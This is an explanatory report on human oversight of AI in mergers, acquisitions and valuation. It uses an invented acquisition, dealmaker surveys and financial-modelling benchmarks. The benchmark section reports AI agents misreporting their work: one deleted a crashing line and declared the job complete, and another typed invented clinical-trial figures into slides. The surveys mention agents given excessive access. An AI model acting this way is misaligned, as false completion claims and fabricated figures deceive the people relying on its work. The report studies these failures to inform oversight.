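# Human oversight of AI in mergers, acquisitions and valuation

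## What is decided in an acquisition, and what does AI now do in one?

In an acquisition, one company buys another; in a merger, two companies combine into one. Bankers and lawyers group both under mergers and acquisitions (M&A) because the work is largely the same. Someone has to find a suitable company, estimate its value, investigate it, agree terms with its owners and win the necessary approvals. In the past three years or so, companies, investment banks and law firms have given more and more of this work to generative AI, software that produces text, spreadsheets and slides from written instructions. They have also begun to use AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as spreadsheets and databases.

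People still make the decisions and answer for them. Human oversight means the arrangements that let named people understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system contributes to a decision. Drawing up a list of possible targets needs less oversight than signing a purchase contract, as an invented deal can illustrate. The buyer is Alder Industries, a listed maker of factory equipment. The target is Brook Pumps, a family-owned manufacturer with 600 employees and yearly sales of $150 million, which Alder will buy for about $200 million.

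### From target search to closing

Alder's management decides which markets to enter and which companies there to approach, usually on the advice of a small in-house deal team. The board of directors, which the shareholders elect to supervise management, approves the strategy and may see a short list. Deal teams used to search through referrals, brokers' listings and spreadsheets. *The Deal Team's New Colleague*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes two replacements. Machine-learning models rank companies against the buyer's criteria using financial filings, patent databases and news, and language software scans press releases and social media for signs that an owner may want to sell. The consultancy Bain & Company (2026) describes an Indian healthcare group that kept its short list by hand and found that many companies coming up for sale were not on it. Its software now searches a larger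 field continuously. Such a tool could bring Brook Pumps to Alder's attention, but probably to its rivals' as well. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, in Legal 500's *How AI Is Democratizing M&A For Buyers And Investors* (2026), points out that if one investor can pick five likely acquisitions out of public data, others have probably picked the same five.

Next, Alder must decide what to offer. Its finance staff and its investment bank build a valuation model, commonly a discounted cash flow (DCF). They forecast the cash Brook will generate each year, reduce each year's figure for time and risk, and add up the results. The discount rate sets the size of the reduction, so at 10% a year, $110 due in twelve months is worth $100 today. Forecasts usually stop after five or ten years, so the model also needs a terminal value, which represents all the cash flows after that. Alder then considers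 synergies, the cost savings or extra revenue it expects from combining the two companies. Management settles on a price range, and for a purchase this size the board will normally want to approve it before Alder makes a binding offer.

AI now does much of the work of building deal models. Baker Donelson reports that synergy estimates and similar models, which once took analysts weeks, now take days. Bain describes a media company that used AI early in a deal to estimate a target's costs from outside, partly by collecting public LinkedIn data on its workforce. Bain says the forecast proved to be "within 90% of actuals" after the deal closed. That is one success, chosen by a firm that sells advice on deals. Faster models are also not necessarily correct, and researchers test correctness with benchmarks. The people who build the models tend to use AI more than the people who rely on them. *AI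 in M&A Dealmaking*, SS&C Intralinks' survey of 400 deal professionals, found that 64% of analysts and associates regularly used AI for valuation, against 44% of partners and managing directors. Twelve percent of the senior group did not use it for valuation at all. At Alder's bank, the person who defends the price to the board may therefore know the tool less well than the analyst who ran it.

If the family is interested in the offer, Alder begins due diligence, the buyer's investigation of a company before committing to buy it. Brook's advisers open a data room, a controlled online store of documents for bidders. Alder's lawyers read the contracts, its accountants test whether the reported profits are real and likely to last, and engineers may inspect the plant. They report their findings, and Alder's management decides whether to go on, lower the price or ask for protection in the purchase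 contract.

Much of diligence is reading, and this is the part AI has changed most. An article in the National Law Review describes a junior lawyer who asks a system for every contract that needs a third party's consent or that the other side may end on a change of control (a change in the company's ownership), with the exact wording and remaining term. The answer comes in minutes, where a first review once took days or weeks. The lawyer must then confirm that the clauses contain what the tool reported and judge which of them matter. If Brook's largest customer can end its contract when the family sells, that one clause may matter more than all the others. AI agents also combine sources, for example by checking customer contracts against the seller's revenue figures for each customer. Reviews can also cover more contracts. Buyers used to sample them or read only the largest, but one Eversheds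 Sutherland client wanted to examine all of a target's roughly 14,000. The firm says this produced more work for its lawyers overall, because experienced people had to look at every exception the software found.

Negotiation settles the price, the form of payment and the division of risk. If the family wants more than Alder will pay now, they can agree on an earnout, a part of the price that Alder pays later if Brook meets agreed targets. The family will also give representations and warranties, which are statements of fact in the contract, such as that Brook has paid its taxes. The family is liable if these prove false. Lawyers draft these terms and management decides what to concede. AI tools compare a draft with the firm's earlier contracts and with published studies of market terms, and mark where it differs. As the National Law Review article observes, a difference may be deliberate,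 and a system that finds a change-of-control clause cannot decide whether it should lead to a lower price, a condition of closing or a concession elsewhere. Practice seems to reflect this, as Deloitte's (2026) survey of generative AI in M&A found that only about a third of organisations were using or piloting AI in negotiation.

Management then sends Alder's board papers with the valuation, the diligence findings and the proposed terms. AI can summarise the findings and draft the papers. The directors may also ask for a fairness opinion, which is a bank's or valuer's written view that the price is fair to a named party from a financial point of view. They then vote on the acquisition, and owe the company legal duties when they do. The family, as Brook's shareholders, decides whether to sell. Once both sides have agreed, authorised officers sign the contract.

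Signing commits the parties, but ownership and money change hands only at closing, often weeks or months later. In between, competition authorities may have to clear the deal, customers may have to consent and Alder may have to arrange its loans. Management and its lawyers decide whether each condition has been met and, if one fails, whether Alder may withdraw. AI tools help answer queries, coordinate the transaction and raise warnings. After closing, the two companies have to be run as one, and AI drafts plans for this too. Bain describes a European bank that used it to write charters for 13 integration teams and to cut the usual preparation time by a quarter.

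### Why mistakes are costly

At $200 million, a 5% error in the price costs Alder $10 million. A manufacturer also rarely buys companies, so it does not have several hundred similar purchases from which to learn how often a tool is wrong. Alder may need years to find out whether the forecast for Brook was accurate.

Brook's data room holds confidential customer prices, designs and employ在ee details, which Alder sees under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Uploading these documents to an outside AI service may break that agreement, especially if the supplier can train its models on them. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, reported in 2026 that some sellers now write NDAs that forbid public AI platforms, or require written consent before a bidder uses AI in diligence.

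Deals are hurried too. Baker Donelson writes that the buyer that reaches conviction fastest usually wins an auction, so a buyer that spends longer on checking risks losing the deal. AI has sped up deals less than the industry once expected. In *AI to Speed Up M&A* (2020), Datasite, a company that runs data rooms, forecast that due diligence would fall from three to six months to less than one month by 2025. McKinsey said in 2026 that generative AI shortened deal cycles by 10% to 30%, according to CFO Dive. In the SS&C Intralinks survey, only 6% of respondents said that AI saved them more than half of their diligence time.

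A closed deal is very hard to undo. By the time Alder discovers a mistake, the family has the money, and Alder may have merged the sales teams, shut a warehouse and replaced Brook's managers. Its only remedy then is usually a claim under the contract, within whatever limits of time and amount the lawyers negotiated.

### Three kinds of human oversight

A person can approve each step before it takes effect, which AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* calls human-in-the-loop. A person can instead monitor a system while it runs, with the power to stop it, which is called human-on-the-loop. Or people can review the work after the system has finished, which *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, calls after-the-loop.

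In Alder's deal, step approval might mean that an AI agent drafts the revenue forecast and waits for an analyst to accept it before moving on to the discount rate. Monitoring would suit the sorting of several thousand documents, with a lawyer watching the results come in and halting the run if the agent starts filing leases as supply contracts. Review afterwards could take place a year after closing, when accountants compare Brook's actual costs with the forecast. The comparison can improve the next valuation but comes too late to change this one.

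Because closing is so hard to reverse, only approval beforehand can protect Alder when it commits. IMDA, the Singapore government's regulator for information technology and media, recommends in its framework for AI agents that organisations define checkpoints where a human must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that they regularly audit the oversight itself. Some of these actions come long before signing. If an agent emails a bid to the family or copies Brook's designs to an outside server, nobody can undo it.

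*Principles into Practice* points out that many people who speak of a human "in the loop" never specify which loop they mean. Alder's directors are in the loop of the purchase, which cannot happen without their vote, but they are outside the loop in which an agent chose comparable companies and filled in a spreadsheet. Unless somebody else approved those choices, the directors' vote is the first human decision on them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites Green's distinction between policies that restrict solely automated decisions and policies that require meaningful human input. A board that votes on a summary it cannot test satisfies the first kind of policy but perhaps not the second.

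### How widely dealmakers use AI

Several firms have surveyed dealmakers, and their headline figures differ widely. The most detailed answers about delegation come from Datasite (2026), which commissioned a research arm of the Financial Times Group to question 1,000 senior dealmakers. Deloitte (2025) ran an earlier survey in the United States, and CFO Dive reported the results of a survey by the consultancy Accenture.

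| Survey | Respondents and date | Main result on use | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 1,000 US corporate and private equity leaders, first half of 2025 | 86% had integrated generative AI into M&A work | Deal advice |
| Bain & Company | More than 300 M&A executives, published 2026 | 45% relied on AI tools | Consulting |
| Accenture, reported by CFO Dive | 650 senior dealmakers in 24 countries, January 2026 | 46% invested in generative AI for work before the deal, 27% for work after it | Consulting |
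| SS&C Intralinks | 400 deal professionals, first quarter of 2026 | 49% had AI fully integrated across most deal stages, 41% partly | Data rooms |
| Datasite | 1,000 senior dealmakers in 27 countries, March 2026 | 50% had AI regularly embedded in due diligence | Data rooms and deal software |
| Deloitte | Corporate and private equity organisations, May 2026 | 90% used AI, 37% at several stages | Deal advice |

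Survey results differ partly because the surveys ask different questions. A firm where one analyst tries out a chatbot may count as a user in one survey but not in another that asks about reliance. For example, Deloitte found that 49% of organisations used AI at closing in 2026, up from 29% a year earlier according to Legal 500, but its question covered pilots as well as regular use. PE Professional's *Would You Let AI Buy a Company?* (2026) reports that in Datasite's survey, 16% used AI heavily at closing and 31% did not use it at all. The two results are compatible if many firms are experimenting. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference in 2025, though, when Deloitte's figure was 86% and Bain's, according to Legal 500, was about one company in five.

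All the sponsors sell something that benefits from wider AI adoption, and all the figures are respondents' reports about their own firms. In the SS&C Intralinks survey, more than two-thirds of partners, managing directors and top executives described AI as fully integrated, but only 29% of associates and analysts, who do most of the hands-on work, agreed. Datasite surveyed only top executives and the level directly below them, so its figures may well be too high. The finding that AI is concentrated in the early, data-heavy work is more trustworthy than any single percentage, because Datasite, Bain and Accenture all reported it.

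Sixty-two percent of Datasite's respondents said that human-only decision-making is no longer defensible in complex transactions, and 45% said that the decision to sign should always remain human. These views are compatible, since someone can want AI in the analysis and a person at the signature. PE Professional reports that another 33% wanted signing to be a human decision informed by AI, and 7% would proceed on an AI recommendation without human review. *The Board Decision Gap* (2026), from Datasite's board-software business Sherpany, reports that 22% were willing to let AI make the final recommendation. That 22% is the remainder after the 45% and the 33%, so it presumably consists of the 7% who would skip human review and about 15% who want a person to check the AI's recommendation.

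Respondents were more relaxed about the steps before signing. SS&C Intralinks found that four in five were comfortable with AI that plans and carries out multi-step deal work on its own, although more than half of those wanted "appropriate guardrails". In the same survey, 80% reported an AI-related incident or near miss in the previous twelve months. The most common kinds were lapses in access control (48%), such as an agent with permission to see or change too much, and invented output that led to inaccurate diligence (40%). Near misses inflate these numbers. A supplier of deal software can try to design against both problems.

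### A current product

OpenAI released one such product on 10 September 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (OpenAI, 2026), it was developed with the banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore and runs on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model. It includes company data from suppliers such as PitchBook and Crunchbase and connects to more than 50 other services, including Datasite. A banker can use it to compare a target with similar companies, test how revenue growth changes the target's value, and turn the result into an editable spreadsheet or presentation in the bank's own template. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that sample slides took about ten minutes to produce and that only institutions cleared by OpenAI can use the product. Anthropic, a rival developer, has sold a version of its Claude model for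 financial analysis since July 2025.

The product's most useful feature for oversight is source tracing, which links figures and claims to the table or passage they came from and highlights it. OpenAI's example is adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, excluding costs that management considers exceptional. If Brook's sellers had excluded a $3 million repair bill as a one-off, Alder's banker could open the note behind the figure and ask whether pumps of that age will need the same repair again. The banker would still have to decide whether the exclusion was justified. A growth rate for 2031 has no source passage to link to, because it is an assumption, whether a person or a model supplied it.

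The other controls concern access. Administrators can decide by role who may use which apps, and can turn an app's read and write functions on or off, so that an agent can, for instance, read a data room without changing anything in it. Banks can set up separate workspaces as information barriers, which keep confidential information about one client's deal from colleagues who don't need it. OpenAI does not train its models on customers' business data by default, and compliance staff can export activity logs for audits and investigations. Logs help with later review, and turning off write functions leaves the action to a person, but neither assures the bank that the valuation in the spreadsheet is right.

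## How well does AI build the financial models used in deals?

A link to a source shows where a number came from, but not whether the spreadsheet built around it works. Researchers test that with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. The earlier financial benchmarks consisted mostly of short-answer questions. Those in the 2025 Finance Agent Benchmark, for instance, take a human expert about 16 minutes each (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026, *BankerToolBench*). The best score listed for it in April 2026 was 64.4%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). An agent that does well on such questions may still be unable to build the workbook that Alder's board would rely on.

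### How BankerToolBench works

BankerToolBench, released in April 2026, tests whether an AI agent can do a junior investment banker's job from the request to the finished files. Most of its creators work for Handshake AI, a company that supplies expert help to AI developers. Of the 502 current and former bankers they consulted, 172 wrote and checked the tasks, and the rest answered surveys or gave interviews about junior bankers' daily work. Of the 100 tasks, 62 come from mergers and acquisitions. These include discounted cash flow valuations, lists of possible buyers, and merger models, which forecast the results of two companies after they combine. Each task is closely based on work its author did at a bank. Bankers took five hours on average to complete a task, and up to 21 hours.

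The agent receives a request phrased roughly as a senior banker would phrase it, with some extra detail about industry conventions. It also gets a folder of documents that stands in for the data room, and tools for looking up market data, company logos and filings with the US securities regulator. All of this information stops at a past date, so the agent cannot look up what happened next. The agent must choose a method, pick comparable companies and settle on assumptions, then produce the files a banker would, usually an Excel workbook and often slides or a written report.

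For each task, experienced bankers wrote a list of criteria, about 150 on average, that an output either passes or fails. A criterion may concern the method, a particular figure, the formatting, or whether a number in the slides matches the same number in the spreadsheet. Each carries a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). The score for a task is:

Score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria passed) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

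Suppose the list for Alder had only four criteria: the model deducts Brook's debt (critical), the synergies start in the right year (major), every sheet states its currency (minor) and the headings use the bank's colours (nice to have). An agent that gets everything right except the debt scores 100 × 9 ÷ 19, or about 47.

Marking 150 criteria by hand for every model and every task would take too long, so Lau and colleagues built an AI grader that can open a workbook and inspect its formulas. To test its accuracy, two bankers separately marked 1,356 criteria across 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The grader agreed with the settled marks 88.2% of the time, compared with 84.6% agreement between the two bankers. Its errors were more often lenient than harsh. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed, and the published error rates imply that it awarded about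 7% more passes than they did, so the scores are probably a little too high.

### The results in April 2026

Lau and colleagues ran nine models, each three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Average score | 58.1 out of 100 |
| Tasks with an acceptable output (a score of about 80 or more) | 16% |
| Tasks with an acceptable output in all three runs | 13% |
| Tasks with no critical failure | 2% |
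| Outputs that bankers rated sendable as they stood | 0% |

The researchers summarized the average score by saying that the best model fails nearly half the criteria. The last row rests on 172 ratings by 21 bankers, who judged work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a five-step scale from unusable to sendable as is. No banker chose the top step. Lau and colleagues counted the top two steps, "sendable as is" and "needs light edits", as acceptable, and chose 80 as the score that best predicted an acceptable rating. Outputs above 80 were 3.35 times as likely to be rated acceptable as those below it, a useful but loose link. The 16% is therefore an estimate based on scores, not the share of all outputs that bankers reviewed and accepted.

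An output can also reach 80 with a serious mistake. If a list has 150 criteria with an average weight of 5, one critical failure lowers the score by only 1.3 points. The bankers had checked that failing any critical criterion would make the work unfit to show a client, so the 2% looks like the better guide for a valuation going to a board. But the 2% is probably too low, because the grader wrongly failed about 7% of the criteria that an output had met. If a task had 20 critical criteria and these grading errors were independent, even a perfect output would be graded as passing all 20 only about a quarter of the time.

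More than half of the bankers said they would still use an AI output as a starting point, The Decoder reported in *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. An analyst at Alder's bank who gets a workable draft in half an hour may well save time, if finding and fixing its faults takes less time than building the model from scratch.

### What kinds of mistakes AI makes

Lau and colleagues used a language model to identify the earliest clear mistake in the record of each failed GPT-5.4 attempt. They then sorted these mistakes into four groups.

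**Code and formulas (41%).** Agents build spreadsheets by writing computer programs, and the programs often contain errors. In one task, an agent wrote a 550-line program to produce a one-page slide about Zoom. The program crashed on a command that does not exist. The agent deleted the line, left the table without its borders and reported that the job was complete. The slide scored 11 out of 100.

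**Reasoning and logic (27%).** In these cases the spreadsheet may run, but the finance is wrong. Some agents valued loss-making companies by multiplying their earnings, which gives a negative price. Others reported that a deal would raise the buyer's earnings per share when the figures meant it would lower them.

**Retrieval and persistence (18%).** Agents gave up looking for data. One needed company filings to compare bonds, but four of its five requests failed. The error message named a tool that lists the available files. The agent had used that tool a step earlier, but it repeated the failed request four times and then built the comparison from the one document it had.

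**Grounding and fabrication (13%).** Agents filled gaps with invented figures. One agent, asked for a table of competing drugs, searched for filings by the maker of eblasakimab, an experimental treatment, and found none. It then typed specific clinical trial results into the presentation with nothing to support them. Invented figures are harder to notice than a crashed program because they look like real ones.

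Merger models were among the weakest areas, with the nine AI models averaging 35.2 on them, against 47.2 for discounted cash flow valuations and 57.5 for identifying targets or buyers. There were only six merger-model tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain. In one task, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from operating expenses. Suppose Alder expected to save $6 million a year by combining its warehouses with Brook's. The same mistake would raise Brook's sales from $150 million to $156 million. Profit before tax might still be right in the first year, because adding $6 million to revenue has the same effect on it as cutting $6 million from costs, so someone who checked only the profit line would miss the error. But any growth rate, tax or stock level that the model calculates from revenue would be wrong, and the gap would widen each year.

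Workbooks from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 looked promising, but most of the key figures were hard-coded, meaning they were typed into cells where a formula should calculate them. Lau and colleagues call this "absolutely unacceptable" in investment banking. GPT-5.4 sometimes did it too. In a model of the software company Datadog buying a smaller one, PagerDuty, it did all the arithmetic in its own program and pasted in the results. Every number could have been correct at the time, but changing the purchase price would not have updated any other figure, and the file scored 22. If Alder raised its offer from $200 million to $210 million the night before a board meeting, a model like that would still show the returns at the old price. Some bankers who compared outputs side by side later admitted that they had not checked for hard-coded values.

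The agents seem to do poorly partly because they lack trade knowledge. Their scores rose clearly when the task authors added notes on banking conventions and layout to the requests. A bank can therefore get better work from agents by writing down its own conventions, although somebody has to keep them current.

### What has changed since April

GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so the April scores understate what agents can now do, though it is hard to say by how much. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, claims 76.1% on BankerToolBench for its M3 model. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* page, last updated in June 2026, lists this as the only result, self-reported and unverified. MiniMax ran the test with different agent software and used one of its own models as the grader. Some of the 18-point difference from GPT-5.4 probably reflects a better model and some may reflect a more generous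 grader. Separating the two would require grading the same files with both graders.

Training on the benchmark's public tasks could also inflate later scores. Lau and colleagues trained a small model on 80 of them and saw its score on the remaining 20 rise from about 1 to 13 out of 100. They ask developers not to train on the tasks and have kept a private set that could reveal whether they did. Developers can also train on similar work without using the benchmark's tasks. Tencent says on its *Hy4 Preview* page that it built training data with its own finance analysts. That kind of training should improve real work as well as test scores.

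In January, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) published another benchmark, *APEX-Agents*, with 480 tasks divided equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They work for Mercor, which, like Handshake AI, sells experts' work to AI developers. At the time, the best agent completed 24.0% of the tasks at the first attempt. By June, the best agent completed 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). In September, Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026) reported that an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3% of the 160 banking tasks at the first attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 69.3%.

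These three figures do not form a single trend. The first two cover all three professions, while the last covers only banking. Mercor also changed the harness, the software around a model that lets it open files, run tools and keep track of a long task. Gemini 3.5 Flash led the June list with 49.6% but scored 11.9% on September's banking list, which used the new harness. Since the model had the same name in both, the drop must come from the choice of tasks, the harness or the settings. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, also warns that its APEX-Agents scores are not directly comparable with Mercor's because the set-ups differ. On BankerToolBench, however, Lau and colleagues found that swapping the harness moved scores by less than three points.

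The 16% figure from April and the 71.3% figure from September come from benchmarks that test very different amounts of work, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much agents improved at banking work.

| | BankerToolBench | APEX-Agents, banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | 5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Tasks that require a finished file | All | 17% |
| Criteria per task | About 150 | Usually fewer than 3 |
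| To pass | About 80 points out of 100 | Every criterion |
| Best result | 16% (GPT-5.4, April 2026) | 71.3% (Gemini 3.7 Flash, September 2026) |

The figures for length, files and criteria come from Lau and colleagues, who have an interest in making a rival's test look easy. *Is Bash All You Need?* independently confirms that most APEX-Agents tasks ask for a written answer. Mercor's sample task has eight criteria and is harder than the averages suggest. The agent receives a finished merger model, changes two assumptions and reports eight percentages, each to two decimal places. It fails if any of them is wrong, even by a rounding error. So APEX-Agents is the stricter test of whether a number is exactly right, but it tests much less of an agent's ability to design a model and lay it out for other people to use. Mercor says that current agents can't reliably build a complex model from scratch.

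### Building a model from nothing

Two newer benchmarks test this. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) gave more than 20 agents 101 spreadsheets to build, the longest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The agent starts with only the inputs, the instructions and a guide to house style. To pass a task, it must answer every numerical question correctly and break very few of the rules of good spreadsheet design. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. GPT-5.4's figure on BankerToolBench was also 16%, but this is a coincidence, as the tasks and pass rules differ.

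On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the agents got fewer than 60% numerically right. Most of the errors came from misreading instructions or from poor professional judgement. One agent, told that staff were paid every two weeks, entered a full month's salary for each payday. Another compared a profit figure that included other operating income with a budget figure that left it out. Many of the workbooks were also hard to change or check, because the agents had fixed the timeline to particular years or packed several calculations into one long formula. Such faults matter even when the answer is right. Poeltl and colleagues recall a mistake people made without AI in 2008, when an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more assets than it intended from the failed bank Lehman Brothers.

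One of their tasks shows how a small mistake can go unnoticed in a large model. The agent must forecast a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days and then value the company as of 20 July 2027. In this layout, Excel's standard function for discounting cash flows gives the value as of 31 December 2026, which is 201 days too early. An agent that doesn't move the value forward still gets a reasonable-looking answer. At a discount rate of 10%, a company valued at $200 million on the earlier date would be worth about $211 million on the correct one, a difference large enough for Alder to lose an auction.

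*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI agents with analysts and finance students. Several of the researchers work for StepFun, a Chinese AI developer. Each participant received three years of a company's accounts and had to produce a complete valuation workbook of eleven sheets, a short memo and a list of sources for the assumptions. Out of 100, senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4, below all 12 senior analysts and 15 of the 18 juniors. Each agent had at most 30 minutes, and an attempt that produced no valid workbook scored zero, so a bank that let its agents run longer might get better results.

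Every agent in the study was better at mechanical construction than at financial judgement, with a median gap of 26 points. The gap for senior analysts was 3.6 points. An agent may link the three financial statements correctly and still choose a growth rate that makes no sense for the company. Some mechanical mistakes also make a model unusable. One workbook passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years, so the researchers capped its score at 40. A plain average would have given it 60.

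Results for GPT-6 Astra, the model that runs OpenAI's product for banks, are mixed. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* (2026) reports that Astra scored 70.3% in September on Mercor's test of single banking questions, which gives partial credit. The leader scored 73.2%. On GDP.xlsx, a test of reasoning across existing workbooks, Astra scored 22.9%, against 38.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. Evident's *New model?* reports that Astra gained points on one test of office skills and lost about as many on a similar one. None of these tests measured the OpenAI product itself.

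### From one task to a whole deal

Even the 71.3% applies to one task at a time, and a deal contains many tasks that depend on each other. Suppose Alder's bank has an agent clean up Brook's past accounts, forecast its sales, value the company, combine it with Alder in a merger model and draw up a table of outcomes at different prices. If the agent gets each task right 71.3% of the time, and success on one has no bearing on success on the next, the chance that it gets all five right is:

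0.713 × 0.713 × 0.713 × 0.713 × 0.713 ≈ 0.18

That is about 18%, or fewer than one deal in five.

The assumption of independence may well be wrong. An agent may handle Brook's accounts correctly because Brook is a simple business, in which case it will probably do the other four tasks well too. BankerToolBench offers some evidence that successes cluster in this way. If GPT-5.4 had the same 16% chance of producing an acceptable output on every task and every run, it would have succeeded in all three runs on about 0.4% of tasks. It actually did so on 13%, so its successes were concentrated on the same few tasks. With the strongest possible clustering, the chance of getting all five tasks right would be 71.3%.

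Linking the tasks can also lower the agent's success rate on each step below 71.3%. In a benchmark, each task starts from correct files, but in a deal the agent starts from its own earlier work, in a longer and messier set of documents. Errors also carry forward, so if the sales forecast is wrong, the valuation built on it will be wrong too. That makes the final result worse but doesn't change the 18%, which counts only the cases in which every step is correct.

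Checking the agent's work between tasks would help. If a reviewer found and corrected half of the agent's errors before the next task began, the success rate per task would rise to about 86% and the chance of five correct tasks to about 46%. This calculation only illustrates how much the result depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, which has to be measured.

All these rates come from tests that differ from a live deal. BankerToolBench uses standardised data about listed American companies. Brook is a family business that files nothing with the securities regulator, so Alder's agent would have to work from whatever the family's accountants put in the data room, some of it incomplete or contradictory. BankerToolBench also leaves out confidential deal information and the rounds of comments in which colleagues revise a model, and APEX-Agents uses invented scenarios. Real deals are probably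 harder for an agent in most of these respects, although a bank can give it templates and past models that the test agents did not have.

Handshake AI and Mercor, which own the tests, also have a commercial reason to make them difficult and to stress the failures. Both benefit if developers believe that their AI models still need bankers' help, and Mercor's results page offers that help. However, both have published their tasks and marking criteria, so a bank that doubts the results can run the tests on its own system. A better check is to have its agent rebuild the financial model for a deal the bank has already closed, then compare the two versions.

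## Which parts of a valuation depend on judgement?

Two bankers could rebuild the financial model for the same closed deal, make no mistakes and still reach valuations tens of millions of dollars apart. A reviewer can check some of the numbers in a valuation by looking them up or recalculating them. Others depend on somebody's view of the future, and the reviewer can only ask whether there are good reasons for them. Even a very small discounted cash flow valuation contains both kinds.

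### A worked example

With five years of forecasts, the formula is:

Value = CF₁ ÷ (1 + r) + CF₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + CF₃ ÷ (1 + r)³ + CF₄ ÷ (1 + r)⁴ + CF₅ ÷ (1 + r)⁵ + TV ÷ (1 + r)⁵

CF₁ to CF₅ are the forecast cash flows, r is the discount rate and TV is the terminal value. Analysts often assume that cash flow grows at a constant yearly rate, g, after the last forecast year. In that case:

TV = CF₅ × (1 + g) ÷ (r − g)

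The discount rate has to be higher than the growth rate, or the later cash flows would add up to an infinite sum.

Suppose Alder's bank expects Brook to generate $10 million, $11 million, $12 million, $13 million and $14 million over the next five years. It uses a discount rate of 9% and assumes growth of 2.5% a year after the fifth year.

| Year | Amount | Divided by | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
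| 1 | 100 | 1.0900 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.1881 | 92.6 |
| 3 | 120 | 1.2950 | 92.7 |
| 4 | 130 | 1.4116 | 92.1 |
| 5 | 140 | 1.5386 | 91.0 |
| Terminal value | 2,207.7 | 1.5386 | 1,434.8 |
| Total | | | 1,894.9 |

Brook is worth about 1,895, or $189.5 million. About 76% of that is terminal value, so most of what Alder would be paying for is cash that nobody has forecast year by year. Two small changes to the assumptions have a large effect:

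| Discount rate | Later growth | Value | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.5% | 1,895 | $189.5 million |
| 8% | 2.5% | 2,249 | $224.9 million |
| 8% | 3% | 2,436 | $243.6 million |

The formulas are correct in all three versions. Yet at $200 million for the whole business, Alder would be overpaying in the first version and getting a bargain in the other two. The results differ because the terminal value is calculated by dividing by r − g, which falls from 6.5% to 5.5% and then to 5%. When the divisor is that small, half a percentage point changes the terminal value a great deal.

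### How far professionals disagree

The differences between real analysts are larger than those in the table. Lu and colleagues, whose benchmark compared AI agents with analysts and students, also collected independent valuations of 65 companies, with two or three professional analysts valuing each company. They treated one analyst's workbook as the answer key and marked another's against it. The median score was 0.33, so typically only a third of the quantities compared were close enough to count as a match. The median gap was 25% in the value per share and 1.47 percentage points in the discount rate. Lowering Brook's 9% discount rate by 1.47 points would raise its value by 30%.

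Some of these workbooks date from different years, but the valuations disagreed even when Lu and colleagues compared only those built from the same year's accounts. The median score in those comparisons was still 0.33, and none of the 14 price comparisons agreed within 10%.

Analysts agreed most often on numbers they could look up. In 66% of comparisons they matched on the risk-free rate, the return on safe government bonds and one component of the discount rate. They matched on next year's revenue in 47%, on terminal growth in 27% and on the complete discount rate in only 13%. The margin for a match differed between quantities, so these percentages give only a rough ranking. They still suggest that a reviewer should not fail an AI agent's valuation merely because it differs from one banker's.

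### What a reviewer can check

| Part of the valuation | Is there a right answer? | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and formulas | Yes | Recalculates the result separately |
| Links between sheets | Yes | Changes an input and watches whether the results follow |
| Past sales, costs and profits | Yes | Traces each figure to the accounts |
| Debt, cash and number of shares | Yes | Reconciles them with loan documents, bank statements and the share register |
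| Forecast | No | Compares it with past results and varies it |
| Discount rate and later growth | No | Varies them and compares them with rates used for similar companies |
| Comparable companies | No | Asks which companies the analyst left out, and tries adding them |
| Synergies | No | Asks who will deliver each saving, by when and at what cost |

Software can do much of the work in the top half of the table. Lu and colleagues wrote automatic tests for eight serious faults, including balance sheets that do not balance, divisions whose sales do not add up to the company's total, citations that lead nowhere, and figures that became public only after the valuation date. The last fault is easy to miss because a forecast that uses later information may look unusually accurate.

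Choices have limits too. Nobody can defend the assumption that a company will grow faster than the economy forever, because it would eventually become larger than the economy. Choices must also be consistent with each other. Faster growth usually requires spending on more machines, stock and staff, but the version of Brook that grows at 3% raises growth without reducing the cash flows. A reviewer could reject it for that reason, even though every formula works.

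AI agents seem to need help with this kind of reasoning. In the study by Lu and colleagues, agents defined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) correctly in 98% of applicable cases. They distinguished maintenance spending from expansion spending in only 2%, and tested the effect of changes in operating assumptions, such as prices or volumes, in 9%. Forty percent of their discount rates were exact multiples of half a percentage point, against 12% in the professional workbooks. This may mean that agents often pick a conventional rate instead of working one out for the company. Even so, their rankings of companies by discount rate agreed with an analyst's about as closely as two analysts' rankings agreed with each other.

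### What forecast does the price imply?

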